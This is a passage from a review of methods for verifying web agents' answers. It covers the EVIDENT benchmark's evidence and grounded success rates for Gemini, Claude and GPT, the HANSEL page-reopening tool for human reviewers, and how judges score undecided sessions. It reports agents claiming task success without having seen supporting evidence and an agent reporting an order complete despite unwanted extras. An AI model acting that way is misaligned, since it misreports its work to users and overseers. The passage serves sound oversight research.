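An agent can also give a correct answer without having checked it. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 220 tasks on real English and Korean websites. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would have to see to justify its answer, such as a product's price or dimensions. The agent could find these facts on any page and in any order.

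Nam and colleagues report three success rates, each stricter than the one before:

- **Task success:** the final answer appears to do what the user asked.
- **Evidence success:** the task succeeded, and the required facts appear in the screenshots.
- **Grounded success:** evidence success, and the screenshots also support the main claims in the answer.

The judge uses only screenshots from the original session. If the fact that justifies an answer was below the fold, the agent can complete the task without the screenshots showing evidence for its answer.

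| Agent | Language | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | English | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini | Korean | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude | English | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude | Korean | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT | English | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| GPT | Korean | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |

In one session, the agent recommended a data course on Coursera, an online course site, as suitable for beginners without leaving the landing page to open the course's page. The recommendation may have been good, but it came from what the model already knew, and the course could have changed since.

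Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini sessions that the judge had marked as successful but missing evidence. All three agreed that something was missing in 25 of them. However, they worked from the same screenshots as the judge, while the agents also received a "textual observation" at each step. If that text included parts of the page below the fold, some of the answers counted as unsupported may have been based on facts that the agents could read but the judge and reviewers could not see.

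Judges also miss things that the captures do show. Nam and colleagues' judge first converts the screenshots into a written list of evidence, then rules from that list. It reached 89% to 97% agreement with people, depending on session length, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the images. But in one case, the list left out details of a product photo that supported the agent's answer, so the judge could not verify them.

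### Reopening pages for a human reviewer

A person checking an agent's answer also has too much to read, because most of the log is irrelevant. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, examined 96 web sessions and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average session mattered for checking the answer.

Their tool, HANSEL, uses a model to pick out the pages that support the answer. It then opens them as live web pages, restores the agent's searches, filters and scroll position, and highlights the relevant text. In one example, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The reviewer could correct the location on the reopened page and see the right results without starting the search again.

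Fourteen people each did eight tasks, half with HANSEL and half with an ordinary chat interface that linked to the agent's sources. Both versions included the step-by-step log. For tasks answered correctly, the average time fell from 168 seconds to 130 with HANSEL, and people found the work easier. They answered correctly in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, so the study is better evidence that HANSEL saves time than that it improves accuracy.

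With a live page instead of a screenshot, a reviewer can scroll further than the agent did and might find the insurance box at the checkout. But HANSEL restores a page by repeating some of the agent's actions, and the shop may have emptied the cart or changed the page by then. The tool would also need a safeguard against clicking "Place order" a second time.

HANSEL could miss evidence of unwanted extras because it selects pages that contributed to the final answer and discards abandoned attempts. The delivery club's tab contributed nothing to the agent's report that the order was complete, so HANSEL would probably leave it out. Zhang and colleagues also labeled most scrolling in the sessions as irrelevant, but a reviewer needs those steps to know how much of a page the agent saw.

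### Pass, fail or undecided

When the evidence is missing, these systems do different things:

| System | What happens when the deciding evidence is missing |
|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | The judge still rules pass or fail, and penalizes an agent that claims success without evidence |
| Wang and colleagues | The probe looks for the evidence, and the agent gets no reward if the judge remains undecided |
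| Sun and colleagues, live application | The system abstains, which counts as a fail in the main scores |
| Sun and colleagues, recording only | The system uses an earlier judgment based on the last five screenshots and the agent's log, but keeps the requirement marked as unknown |
| Nam and colleagues | The agent can pass the task but fails on evidence |
| Zhang and colleagues | HANSEL has no supporting page to show, and the person decides |

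How to score an undecided session depends on what the score is for. In training, rewarding a bad session teaches the agent to repeat it, so withholding the reward is a reasonable precaution. Treating "undecided" as proof of failure is harder to defend, because Sun and colleagues' figures for desktop tasks imply that roughly half of the sessions on which their system abstained had succeeded. When the system did reach a verdict on those tasks, it was right 88.7% of the time.

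Wang and colleagues trained their judge with a scoring rule that discouraged it from ever remaining undecided. A correct verdict scored 1 point, or 0.7 if the judge had used the probe. A wrong verdict scored −0.7, or −0.3 after using the probe, and ending undecided scored −1. Even a coin toss would average 0.15 points without the probe. This rule makes sense for a system that has to score thousands of training sessions, but would be a poor one for a dispute over money, where a confident guess could cost someone a refund.

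In a dispute, the judge should rule separately on what happened and on what the agent perceived. For the insurance box, a complete log of the agent's input could show what the agent perceived without showing what happened. The judge should also name the missing view, such as "the page below 720 pixels", so that a reviewer knows what to look for.

Unwanted extras need particular care because a judge can't mark a requirement as unknown if it never wrote it down. Both VeriCUA systems limit their models to requirements that follow from the user's request. Sun and colleagues' instructions also require exact counts, which is how their system caught the extra video clips. A judge of shopping tasks could likewise always include the requirement that the order contain nothing the user didn't ask for. At checkout, that requirement would remain unknown until the judge had opened the order details.
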